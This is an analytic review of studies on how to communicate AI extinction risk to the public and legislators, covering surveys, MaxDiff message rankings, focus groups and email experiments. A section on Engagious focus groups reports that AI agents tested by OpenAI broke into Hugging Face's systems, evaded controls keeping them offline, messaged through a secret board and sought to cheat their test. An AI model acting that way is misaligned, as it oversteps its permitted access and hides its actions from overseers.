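Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if 29 in every 35 people who change their minds move up than if half of them do. The calculation is correct, but 29 in 35 is the proportion they observed, so the ratio compares pure chance with the hypothesis that best fits the data after the fact. The ratio is a good reason to believe that the answers shifted, but it doesn't show why, because people who were reporting what the speaker hoped to hear would also have moved up. Anonymous answers reduce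 that pressure, as Kestin and Soares say, but don't remove it.

Self-selection is the more obvious weakness. People who attend a lecture with that title are unlike the public, and their median estimate before it began was 50%, compared with 15% in the Rethink Priorities poll. The lecture may have less effect on people who would never attend one. Also, 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second or could not be matched to it. If none of them had changed their minds, the mean rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and it could be smaller still if those who left early had found the talk unconvincing.

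Unlike the polls of April and June 2023, the two Harvard surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news can't explain the change. It would be useful to compare this audience with one that heard the best case against Soares. If that audience lowered its estimates by 6 points, it would show that people tend to agree with the last speaker they heard.

### How public awareness changed over nearly four years

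The effects of single messages fade, and the Observatory did not check how long its own lasted. A different approach is to ask new samples the same question year after year. Since December 2022 the Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and has counted how many mention AI, robots or computers. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) gives the results up to December 2025, and the Observatory's 2026 update adds the latest.

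| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 update | 34% |

The question never mentions AI, so people can't agree that AI is a threat just to be polite, which makes it a much stricter test than a direct question. In a poll of 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Judging by the Observatory's figure, about half of them would not have thought of AI if asked to name threats to humanity.

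Readers objected that a person can know the arguments about AI and still consider three other dangers more likely. The Observatory replied that few people have three serious extinction worries, and that many people give a number when asked for a probability instead, sometimes a high one, without seeing any danger from AI. It doesn't consider any single percentage very meaningful and trusts the trend more. With about 300 people per survey, the latest rise of 10 points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17, so awareness almost certainly increased among the kind of people who take these surveys.

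Awareness rose by 5 points in the four months after ChatGPT became widely known, and by 10 points in less than a year up to the 2026 survey. The Observatory attributes the 10-point rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems. Awareness rose by only 3 points from April 2023 to April 2024, the year that included the CAIS statement and most of the first wave of famous signatories. With samples of this size, the true change that year could be zero or as high as 8 points, and expert warnings also accompanied the 2026 incidents. Still, the series better supports the idea that people respond to what AI does than the idea that they respond to what scientists say about it.

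Outside news may also move opinion within weeks. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed on 20 September 2026, in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the risk of extinction between the two polls, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Organisers of a campaign that began in late August could have mistaken the 3-point rise for its effect. The rise could also be sampling error, since each poll had only about 1,300 respondents.

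The Observatory's samples may also exaggerate the national trend. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The Observatory recruits its participants on Prolific, where liberals, the group whose concern was rising, are overrepresented. Weighting its answers by political views would show how much of the increase from 7% to 34% remains.

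## Ranking tests: extinction against jobs, children and other concrete harms

Someone writing a petition or a 30-second advertisement has to decide whether to mention extinction, lost jobs or harm to children. Most of the experiments described so far help little with this choice, because they compare a warning with no message or with something irrelevant. Ranking tests instead show people messages about different harms and ask which is strongest.

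*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind that other campaigners have since cited. It was a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The paper concludes that messages about jobs and children can mobilise the public and that messages about existential risk can't. The data support only the narrower claim that Americans found three messages about existential risk less compelling than most of the alternatives.

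### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question shows a respondent a few messages, in a different mix each time, and the respondent picks the most and the least compelling. After enough questions, the choices produce a score for every message.

Suppose that 100 people see the same four messages once.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
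|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The simplest score is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of times the message appeared. For extinction that is (10 − 50) / 100 = −0.40. The four scores add up to zero because every person picks one "most" and one "least".

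Analysts often replace this count with a statistical model that gives each message a strength, u. The probability that someone picks message i as the most compelling of the four on the screen is then

exp(u_i) / [exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + exp(u_3) + exp(u_4)]

If the jobs message has a strength of 1 and the other three have 0, the jobs message wins 48% of the time. Adding 5 to all four strengths leaves that share unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. MaxDiff therefore can't distinguish a set of powerful messages from a set of useless ones if the gaps between them are the same.

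MaxDiff has an advantage over rating scales, on which people can give everything a high mark. Because it makes people choose, it separates messages much more clearly than the AI Impacts poll, whose ratings were closely bunched.

### Jobs first, existential risk last

The survey of 1,063 Americans took place on 20 and 21 October 2025. Quotas and weighting made the sample resemble the country in age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and kept them as similar in length as they could. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages, so the average respondent saw every message three or four times and every theme about ten times.

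Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored well, and their scores were closer together than those of any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People tended to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

Among the messages on jobs and children, those that described a risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or to what other people think. This fits the AI Impacts poll, where the expert-opinion argument did poorly, but the support is weak. Each theme had only three messages, so a comparison of tactics within a theme depends on one or two sentences per tactic.

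Age and politics changed the order somewhat. People aged 65 and over, especially those with grown-up children, responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs. Women favoured the messages about children more than men did. People without children still ranked that theme second. Messages about inequality did relatively well among people aged 25 to 34, as did those about mental health among people aged 35 to 44. The messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

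The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in its results section the theme was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The stronger claim also appears in the summary on the web page for Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, and *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a new AI communications body, repeats that the theme did worst in "every demographic group". The exception for young adults may not mean much, since a sample of this size would contain only about 120 people of that age.

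### What last place can't show

Each theme appeared on screen more than 10,000 times, so chance differences in who answered probably had little effect on the overall order of these 18 messages. It is much less certain that the order applies to the themes in general, because the test included only three sentences about extinction and campaigners could say many other things about it.

The mental health theme's average was low mainly because people disliked one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Without that message, the average was about zero, which means that people picked the other two as most and least compelling about equally often. One badly written message could have lowered the existential risk theme's average in the same way. If the themes made no difference and only the writing mattered, existential risk would still have a one in six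 chance of coming last. The agreement between age groups doesn't reduce this problem, because they all read the same three messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages, but still conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". A ranking can't establish this, because the survey had no control group that answered the same questions about AI after reading an irrelevant message or none. If 3% of people signed a petition for AI regulation after reading nothing, 5% after reading about extinction and 6% after reading about jobs, a ranking by signatures would put extinction below jobs, even though the extinction message had raised signatures by two thirds.

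Respondents also gave only their opinions of the messages, though the purpose was to find out which ones would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. People are not very good at predicting this, and in the AI Impacts poll their ratings of an argument were a poor guide even to changes in their own estimates.

The project's own focus groups are a reason to doubt that a compelling message leads to action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So the theme with the highest score may worry many workers without leading many of them to write to their legislators.

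An average can also hide the people who matter most to a campaign. Suppose that 90 people in 100 find a message about extinction the weakest of those tested and 10 find it the strongest. The message will rank last by a wide margin, but if those 10 join an organisation and the people who prefer the jobs message do nothing, extinction was the better choice. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that a few people do most of the campaigning, and they recommend concentrating on two groups identified in an earlier survey of five countries. One group, which they call the World Guardians, is older and more affluent than average, votes often and signs petitions. Its members are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. A message about humanity's future might do better with them than with the average American, but the published ranking is broken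 down by age, vote and similar categories, not by these groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches as evidence that talk of extinction has not interested people. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in late May 2023, when the CAIS statement appeared, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. But this compares a one-sentence statement with the death of a child, and people search for what is in the news. They also warn that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

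Concrete messages may still be a good choice. People in the headline experiments also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and a campaigner with room for only one sentence should probably choose the one that more people find compelling. A longer message can combine themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) favours a narrative that starts with present harms, continues with a real incident and ends with catastrophe. A ranking of single themes can't show how well such a combination works.

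### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction might fail, all taken from research on other subjects. They say they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

Mortality avoidance is the idea that people who are reminded of death protect themselves by thinking about something else. It comes from terror management theory, which studies how knowing that we will die affects behaviour. The survey's results fit this idea badly. Weapons of mass destruction also kill many people, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. Focus group members also kept returning to the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, which is hard to explain if they were avoiding thoughts of death. The theory might still apply to thoughts of one's own death, but nobody has tested that here.

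Exponential growth bias is people's well-documented tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Someone who sees today's AI make silly mistakes may not realise how much better it could be in a few years, and so may dismiss warnings about superhuman systems. The bias would explain why people think the danger is far off. If it also made them think the danger was small, their estimates of extinction risk should be low, but the public's typical estimate is higher than the researchers'.

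The third explanation is that people lack a personal connection to extinction. They remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and losing a job is easier to picture than the end of the species. This explanation has the most support, since it fits the earlier findings on stories with an identifiable victim and on writing about one's own life after a disaster. Yet the oldest respondents, most of whom have presumably retired, were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. If the explanation is right, "personal" has to include the people one loves or feels responsible for. An extinction message could then be personal too, for example if it described what would happen to the reader's grandchildren.

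Another possible explanation is that people don't see what they could do about extinction. By contrast, a worried parent can take away a phone, and a town can refuse planning permission for a data centre. If so, an extinction warning should be more effective when it comes with a specific, achievable demand, which would be easy to test.

### Why rank messages at all?

The interest in rankings comes from a theory of how laws get made. In this theory, politicians act on AI only when many voters care about it, and the quickest way to make voters care is to talk about harms they already recognise. Pressure over chatbots and suicide could then lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

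That is plausible, but the ranking isn't evidence for it. The authors concede that a campaign about everyday harms might produce only a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots, and leave catastrophic risk unchanged. A person who signs a petition about teenagers and chatbots hasn't asked for anything that would stop a company from losing control of a powerful model. Whether the wider law follows depends on what legislators and campaigners do next, which a survey of the public can't measure. An experiment could at least compare support for safety tests of the most advanced systems between people who have read a message about children and people who have read one about extinction.

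### A British trial with a real petition

Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, describes the design needed to test the claim about mobilisation. Different people in a representative poll would get messages about different harms, and the study would record both their intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. According to the proposal, almost no research of this kind exists.

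The closest test so far is a preregistered trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

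The British result is better evidence against leading with extinction than the American ranking, because each group read about a different harm and nobody had to choose between themes. It also shows how much a ranking depends on which harms are tested. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no messages about the environment, but far behind environmental harm in Britain. The post's author, who wants campaigners to lead with concrete harms, infers that the most mobilising ones are specific, local, fightable and immediate.

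The index has probably been rescaled, because its top item, environmental harm, scores exactly 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 describes its position relative to environmental harm. It does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that extinction had a seventh of the effect on signatures. The petition figure covers all participants together, so it doesn't show which texts produced the signatures. Comparing signatures by group, including any group that read nothing about AI harms, would be far more useful than the index.

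The post also cites the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, by contrast, awareness of AI as an extinction threat rose in every round. The surveys asked different people different questions, so both may be accurate. Together they do not support the simple conclusion that years of warnings have put the public off the subject.

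### Five anonymous quotations

Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2026 by the Institute for Family Studies, an American research organisation concerned with marriage and children. Some respondents came from a national sample and the rest from six states. They read statements by five public figures, in random order and without the names, and said whether they agreed.

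| Speaker | Content of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment" | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against "the working man" and puts a rich elite in power | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI | The US should cut red tape and build more AI infrastructure | 35% |
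| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

None of the statements mentions a catastrophe, so the test can't rank extinction against anything. The test also measures agreement, and the Pope's statement may have beaten Hawley's attack on AI only because few people would oppose asking companies to respect justice and life. Hawley's statement, the harshest, was not far ahead of the hopeful ones, beating Altman's by just 6 points.

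The same survey's questions on legal liability are more informative about catastrophic risk. Toscano and Stone described five harms and asked whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties for each. Support for penalties was 70% when a chatbot persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% when it gives instructions to a terrorist and 69% when an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. It was lower for a major error in a legal case (58%) and for wrong answers to a student (43%).

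People were about as ready to punish a company for a rogue AI as for the death of a teenager, the kind of harm that campaigners consider most moving. This doesn't contradict the MaxDiff result, because respondents could support penalties in every case, whereas MaxDiff would have forced them to put one harm last. The questions also described each harm as having already happened, so nobody had to believe that a rogue AI was likely. A blackout at a power plant is far less severe than extinction, but it is a loss-of-control scenario that people can picture.

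Toscano and Stone also ran a voting experiment, in which they randomly told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI: making companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Voters of both parties preferred candidates who would make companies liable. Random assignment makes this a stronger design than the test of quotations, though they advise readers to take people's reports about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". None of the candidates talked about catastrophic risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether voters would reward one who did. The institute had also campaigned against limits on state regulation, so its choice of positions was not neutral.

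### Videos about lost jobs

Two months later the polling firm Blue Rose Research published *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a presentation that combines polls with message tests. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the firm had tested more than 1,000 social media videos in survey experiments, measuring how much each raised support for the Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI did better than videos on other topics.

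The example in the presentation claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. It then promises a guaranteed new job, income protection of up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, with corporations and billionaires paying for it. A viewer may like the video for these promises and not care about AI. A rise in support for a party is also different from a rise in support for regulating AI or in worry about it.

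The presentation reports no result for a video about extinction. Its only evidence on advanced AI is a poll question in which 69% said that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful and 17% said it would be mostly beneficial. These answers are reactions to a hypothetical and don't show how a warning about such AI would affect anyone's vote.

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for faster adoption of new technology, called the presentation a Democratic messaging document, accused the firm of asking leading questions and said the 75% claim had no credible empirical basis.

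ITIF is right about some of the questions. One made people choose between help for workers who lose their jobs, "even if that means limiting" tech companies' profits, and incentives for innovation, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Someone who wants both innovation and help for workers has no good answer. The objection to the 75% figure is more serious for campaigners. If an invented number made the video persuasive, a truthful version might not work. A video that cited an honest expert estimate of extinction risk would have to compete with figures like the 75%, which are larger and concern a harm viewers can picture.

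Other parts of the criticism are weaker. ITIF says the firm primed people with the idea of a rigged economy before asking about AI, but the firm asked about a rigged economy in a December 2025 survey and about AI and jobs in separate surveys in March 2026. ITIF also says the firm buried its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic, but that result is on the same slide as the 69%. The slide also shows that only 18% were optimistic when asked about AI's long-term impact on society. The gap between 44% and 18% is a good reason not to treat either number as the public's real opinion.

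The presentation's figures on salience show that all of these rankings are a poor guide to votes. In early 2026 AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, even though it had risen more than any other over the previous year. A message about jobs can beat one about extinction even if few people vote on AI.

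## Executives' warnings against a real incident: focus groups in July and August 2026

The ranking tests suggest that an extinction warning makes a weak opening, but they don't show what would persuade an audience to take one seriously later in a message. Engagious, an American messaging firm, tried two approaches with focus groups in 2026. In July it told them that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophe, and in August it told them about AI agents that had broken into another company's computers. Engagious reports that the executives' warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, and that the incident had "a sizable persuasive effect".

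### The two scripts

In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial while listening to a message, so researchers can see which sentences win them over or put them off. Engagious ran its first round on 28 and 29 July and its second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It planned to start with harms that people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then argue for regulation.

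The July script failed at the middle step, which argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. For August, Engagious replaced their warnings with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and exchanged messages through unauthorised channels. They were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test, and OpenAI was running them with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

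Most of the August participants had not heard about Hugging Face before their session, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering. The firm now recommends a message in four steps:

1. Present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem, namely the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI itself threatens humans.
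4. Six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, AI companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch", the government would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

The third step doesn't mention extinction by name, so a participant could have found all of it more plausible in August without thinking extinction any more likely.

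### Did the incident cause the difference?

The comparison between July and August can't show whether the incident persuaded people, though it could well have. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the scripts differed in more than their evidence for catastrophe.

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
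| Complaint about AI's effect on people | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Apparently not acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

The second change probably helped on its own, since Engagious reports that "dehumanizing" scored much better. July's participants had not thought that AI was making them dumber. The third may have helped too, because people who think "this is just *Terminator*" may be more willing to listen to a speaker who admits the resemblance first. The August participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious suggests that its own mention of Hollywood may have prompted them.

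A bigger problem is that the firm removed the executives when it added the incident. Conservatives may have become more receptive simply because they were no longer being asked to trust the heads of AI companies. A script with neither the executives nor the incident might have done nearly as well, or one with both might have done best.

News coverage is a less likely explanation, because if most of the August participants hadn't heard about Hugging Face, the coverage can't have changed many of their minds. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, so the story was already public a week before the first round. Between the rounds, on 5 August, OpenAI revealed that the agents had used a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The detailed technical reports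 appeared on 26 August, after the last session.

The participants were unfamiliar with the story, which limits how far the result applies now that the incident has had far more publicity. As with the climate consensus message, people who already know the story have less to learn from it.

Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, the dial scores or who paid for the research. Focus groups are usually small. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump* (2026) describes two sessions of the firm's Swing Voter Project, a series of monthly online groups, with 12 voters in total and a warning that this is not a scientific poll.

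Suppose each round of dial tests included 20 conservatives, and the message convinced 8 of them (40%) in July and 14 (70%) in August. If the two scripts were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The uncertainty would be greater in practice, because people in a focus group hear and influence one another. Engagious also rewrote its script after a disappointing round, and if July's conservatives happened to be unusually sceptical, the next group would probably have been more receptive to any script.

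The test was also fairly easy for the pro-safety side. Engagious tested an opposing "techno-optimistic" script, but participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, and they didn't think AI would solve its own energy problem. A competent opponent would address the incident directly, saying that it happened in an internal test with reduced safeguards, that it didn't affect OpenAI's customer data, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its controls. Objections lowered many people's estimates in the AI Impacts poll, and nobody knows how persuasive the Hugging Face story would be after such a reply.

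An online experiment could answer most of these questions with four versions of the same script: executives only, incident only, both, and neither. With 800 people per version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from either element. Testing whether executives persuade liberals but not conservatives would take about four times as many people, or 12,800, to detect a gap of 0.1, because each group's estimate uses only half the sample and the difference between two such estimates is noisier still. As of October 2026, Engagious does not appear to have published a third round.

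### Why executives might fail to convince

AI executives know what their systems can do, and they seem to speak against their own interest when they say their products could cause a catastrophe. But the warnings may serve as advertising, as Emily Bender and other critics argue. Listeners can also see that Musk, Altman and Amodei continue to build the technology they warn about, and may conclude that they don't mean it.

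The conservatives' reaction is a little surprising, because Musk spent heavily on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and might have convinced some of them by himself. The script named all three men together, so it's unclear which of them, if any, put people off.

Later polls found widespread distrust of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports on an October poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three quarters of them, and about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from political groups backed by AI companies or their executives. One of the poll's two sponsors,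 Guardrails Action, campaigns for strong AI regulation, so the choice of questions was not neutral.

Distrust of a company doesn't necessarily make its warnings less persuasive. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may readily believe one that admits to a danger. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in also comes from a company, OpenAI, but OpenAI was admitting to something that had already happened, and another company had reported it first. Altman's prediction of a future catastrophe can't be checked in that way.

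In September, after the focus groups, Amodei argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and Altman and Musk also called for stronger safeguards. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* reports that Trump rejected new rules because he said they would benefit China. Conservatives who hear the executives' warning now may also have heard Trump reject new rules, which could make the warning even less persuasive than it was in the focus groups.

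The July result is weak evidence of how people would react to the expert surveys. Engagious doesn't report using a probability in either script, although Musk and Amodei have both given figures in public. A conservative who doubts three rich executives might react differently to a median estimate from thousands of researchers, most of whom don't run AI companies.

### What a listener can learn from the incident

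The August script may have done better because an incident gives people evidence they can weigh themselves, whereas an executive's warning gives them a conclusion to accept. This explanation fits the AI Impacts poll, where the argument from expert opinion came last. Vividness probably matters less here. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends examples that are easy to imagine, but the participants could already imagine *Terminator* and lacked a reason to think that anything like it could happen.

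The incident is strong evidence for only part of the case for catastrophe. A simple way to see this is to split a person's estimate into two factors:

chance of catastrophe = chance that AI escapes human control × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will ever escape control and a 20% chance that an escape would end in catastrophe. His estimate is 2%. If the Hugging Face story raises the first number to 90%, his estimate rises to 18%. But the story may also change the second number. He could reason that agents escaped, people noticed, and life went on, and lower it from 20% to 5%. His estimate would then be only 4.5%. (The formula leaves out catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI, about which the incident shows less.)

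Both reactions are reasonable. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that, without proper safeguards, AI agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The company didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the main intrusion began, which is worrying. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone. Engagious did not report probability estimates, so it isn't clear which reaction was more common.

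A campaigner who uses the story should therefore describe it accurately. If a script implied that the agents had plotted against humanity, an opponent could discredit the whole message by quoting OpenAI's report.

### Support for regulation without fear of catastrophe

In the July round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This is the most important finding for campaigners, because much of the interest in expert estimates assumes that people must believe in the danger before they will want laws against it. If people already support the laws for other reasons, campaigns may not need to persuade them about the probability of extinction.

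The result is plausible, because people can support each policy without fearing catastrophe. People who dislike a data centre near their homes want a say in whether a company builds it. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China and other countries would get advanced chips and use them against the United States, which is a reason to support export controls. Larger surveys also found broad support for regulation before the recent alarm. Social Europe describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

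Still, a few small groups can't establish that worry makes no difference to support. The participants might also have had very different priorities if they could have chosen only one of the six proposals. Local control over data centres would do little to prevent a catastrophe, while testing AI systems before release might do a lot. Support for the whole package therefore doesn't show that people would fight for the proposals that matter most to someone who fears extinction.

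Belief in the danger probably matters more for drastic measures such as a pause in AI development, the one policy on which the fearful article in the Oxford experiment had an advantage. Still, some people who believe in the danger do not support a pause. In The Blaze's breakdown of the September 2026 Politico poll by 2024 vote, 61% of people on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 44% wanted a pause, so at least 17% saw such a risk and did not support one. On the left, the figures were 72% and 58%.

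Engagious heard some objections that a higher estimate of the risk would not answer, though a better-designed law might. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried, as Trump does, that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

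## Emails about AI policy to 7,300 state legislative offices

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 offices. They randomly varied the content of the emails. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), they report that both stories and expert information about AI raised engagement by roughly 30% compared with a plain introduction to the think tank.

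None of the emails included a probability of extinction, and the think tank sent them about a year before ChatGPT appeared and a year and a half before the CAIS statement. But as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns legislators to receive such a probability, so this experiment is the nearest evidence on how their offices treat expert information about AI.

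### What the emails contained

Each office received one of six emails, all of which included an invitation to a December 2021 webinar for state legislators. The emails had three types of content (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some contained a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China or the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others contained neutral facts and came with fact sheets. The control emails contained only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

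Schiff and Schiff also varied the frame, the aspect of AI that an email emphasised. One frame was economic and geopolitical competition, and the other was social and ethical questions. With three types of content and two frames, there were six versions of the email.

The "expert information" in this experiment consisted of facts about AI, not experts' estimates of extinction risk. Offices could easily respond differently to a statement such as "the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction", because they would have to decide whether to trust the researchers' judgement instead of judging the facts themselves. The experiment also doesn't compare concrete harms with expert information, because the Williams story describes a concrete harm to an identifiable victim but the China story describes a rivalry and no particular harm.

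Offices in the control group also received an email from a respectable organisation that works on AI and could sign up for the same webinar. The experiment therefore measures only what a story or a fact sheet adds to such an email, not the full effect of contacting an office.

### How many offices responded

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the link to a story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. (Schiff and Schiff's 2024 article gives 30% for stories.) These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices that engaged depends on the engagement rate in the control group. The table shows the number of engaged offices for three possible control group rates, assuming that each type of content went to a third of the offices, or about 2,400.

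| Share of control offices that engaged | Control | Expert information | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 | 61 | 64 |
| 5% | 120 | 154 | 161 |
| 10% | 240 | 307 | 322 |

If the control rate was 5%, the stories and facts together won over about 75 more offices out of 4,800, or one for every 65 emails. That is still a good return given how little an email costs.

The control rate was probably higher than 2%. In a simple comparison between two groups of 2,400, an increase of 28% is statistically significant only if at least 4.4% of the control offices engaged, and an increase of 34% only if at least 3.1% did. So if both increases were significant, the control rate was probably around 4% or higher. It could have been slightly lower if the analysis adjusted for differences between offices.

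Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories are "just as effective" as expert information. The data are consistent with that, but also with a moderate difference. If the control group's engagement rate were 5%, the expert emails would have engaged 6.4% of offices and the stories 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.1 to +1.7 points, so stories could be anywhere from a sixth less effective than expert information to a quarter more effective.

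The two frames also did equally well among both Democrats and Republicans. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because politicians often discuss AI as a tool of innovation. It suggests that an organisation can get an office's attention without presenting AI as an economic race.

Evidence from Congress points the other way. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2021. Members of Congress tended to talk more about AI after the public did, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side, not its ethics. Both results can be right, since privately opening an email about a wrongful arrest commits a legislator to nothing, while a member of Congress who posts about it has chosen a subject to be known for. The Twitter study shows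 only which group talked first, so some outside event could have prompted both.

### What a click shows

A click shows that somebody in the office, often a staff member, was curious. It doesn't show that the legislator heard about the email, agreed with it or changed position. Someone may click on a story about facial recognition because they think the police were right. The heading "Narratives can be just as persuasive as expert information" in Schiff and Schiff's 2024 article therefore goes beyond what they measured.

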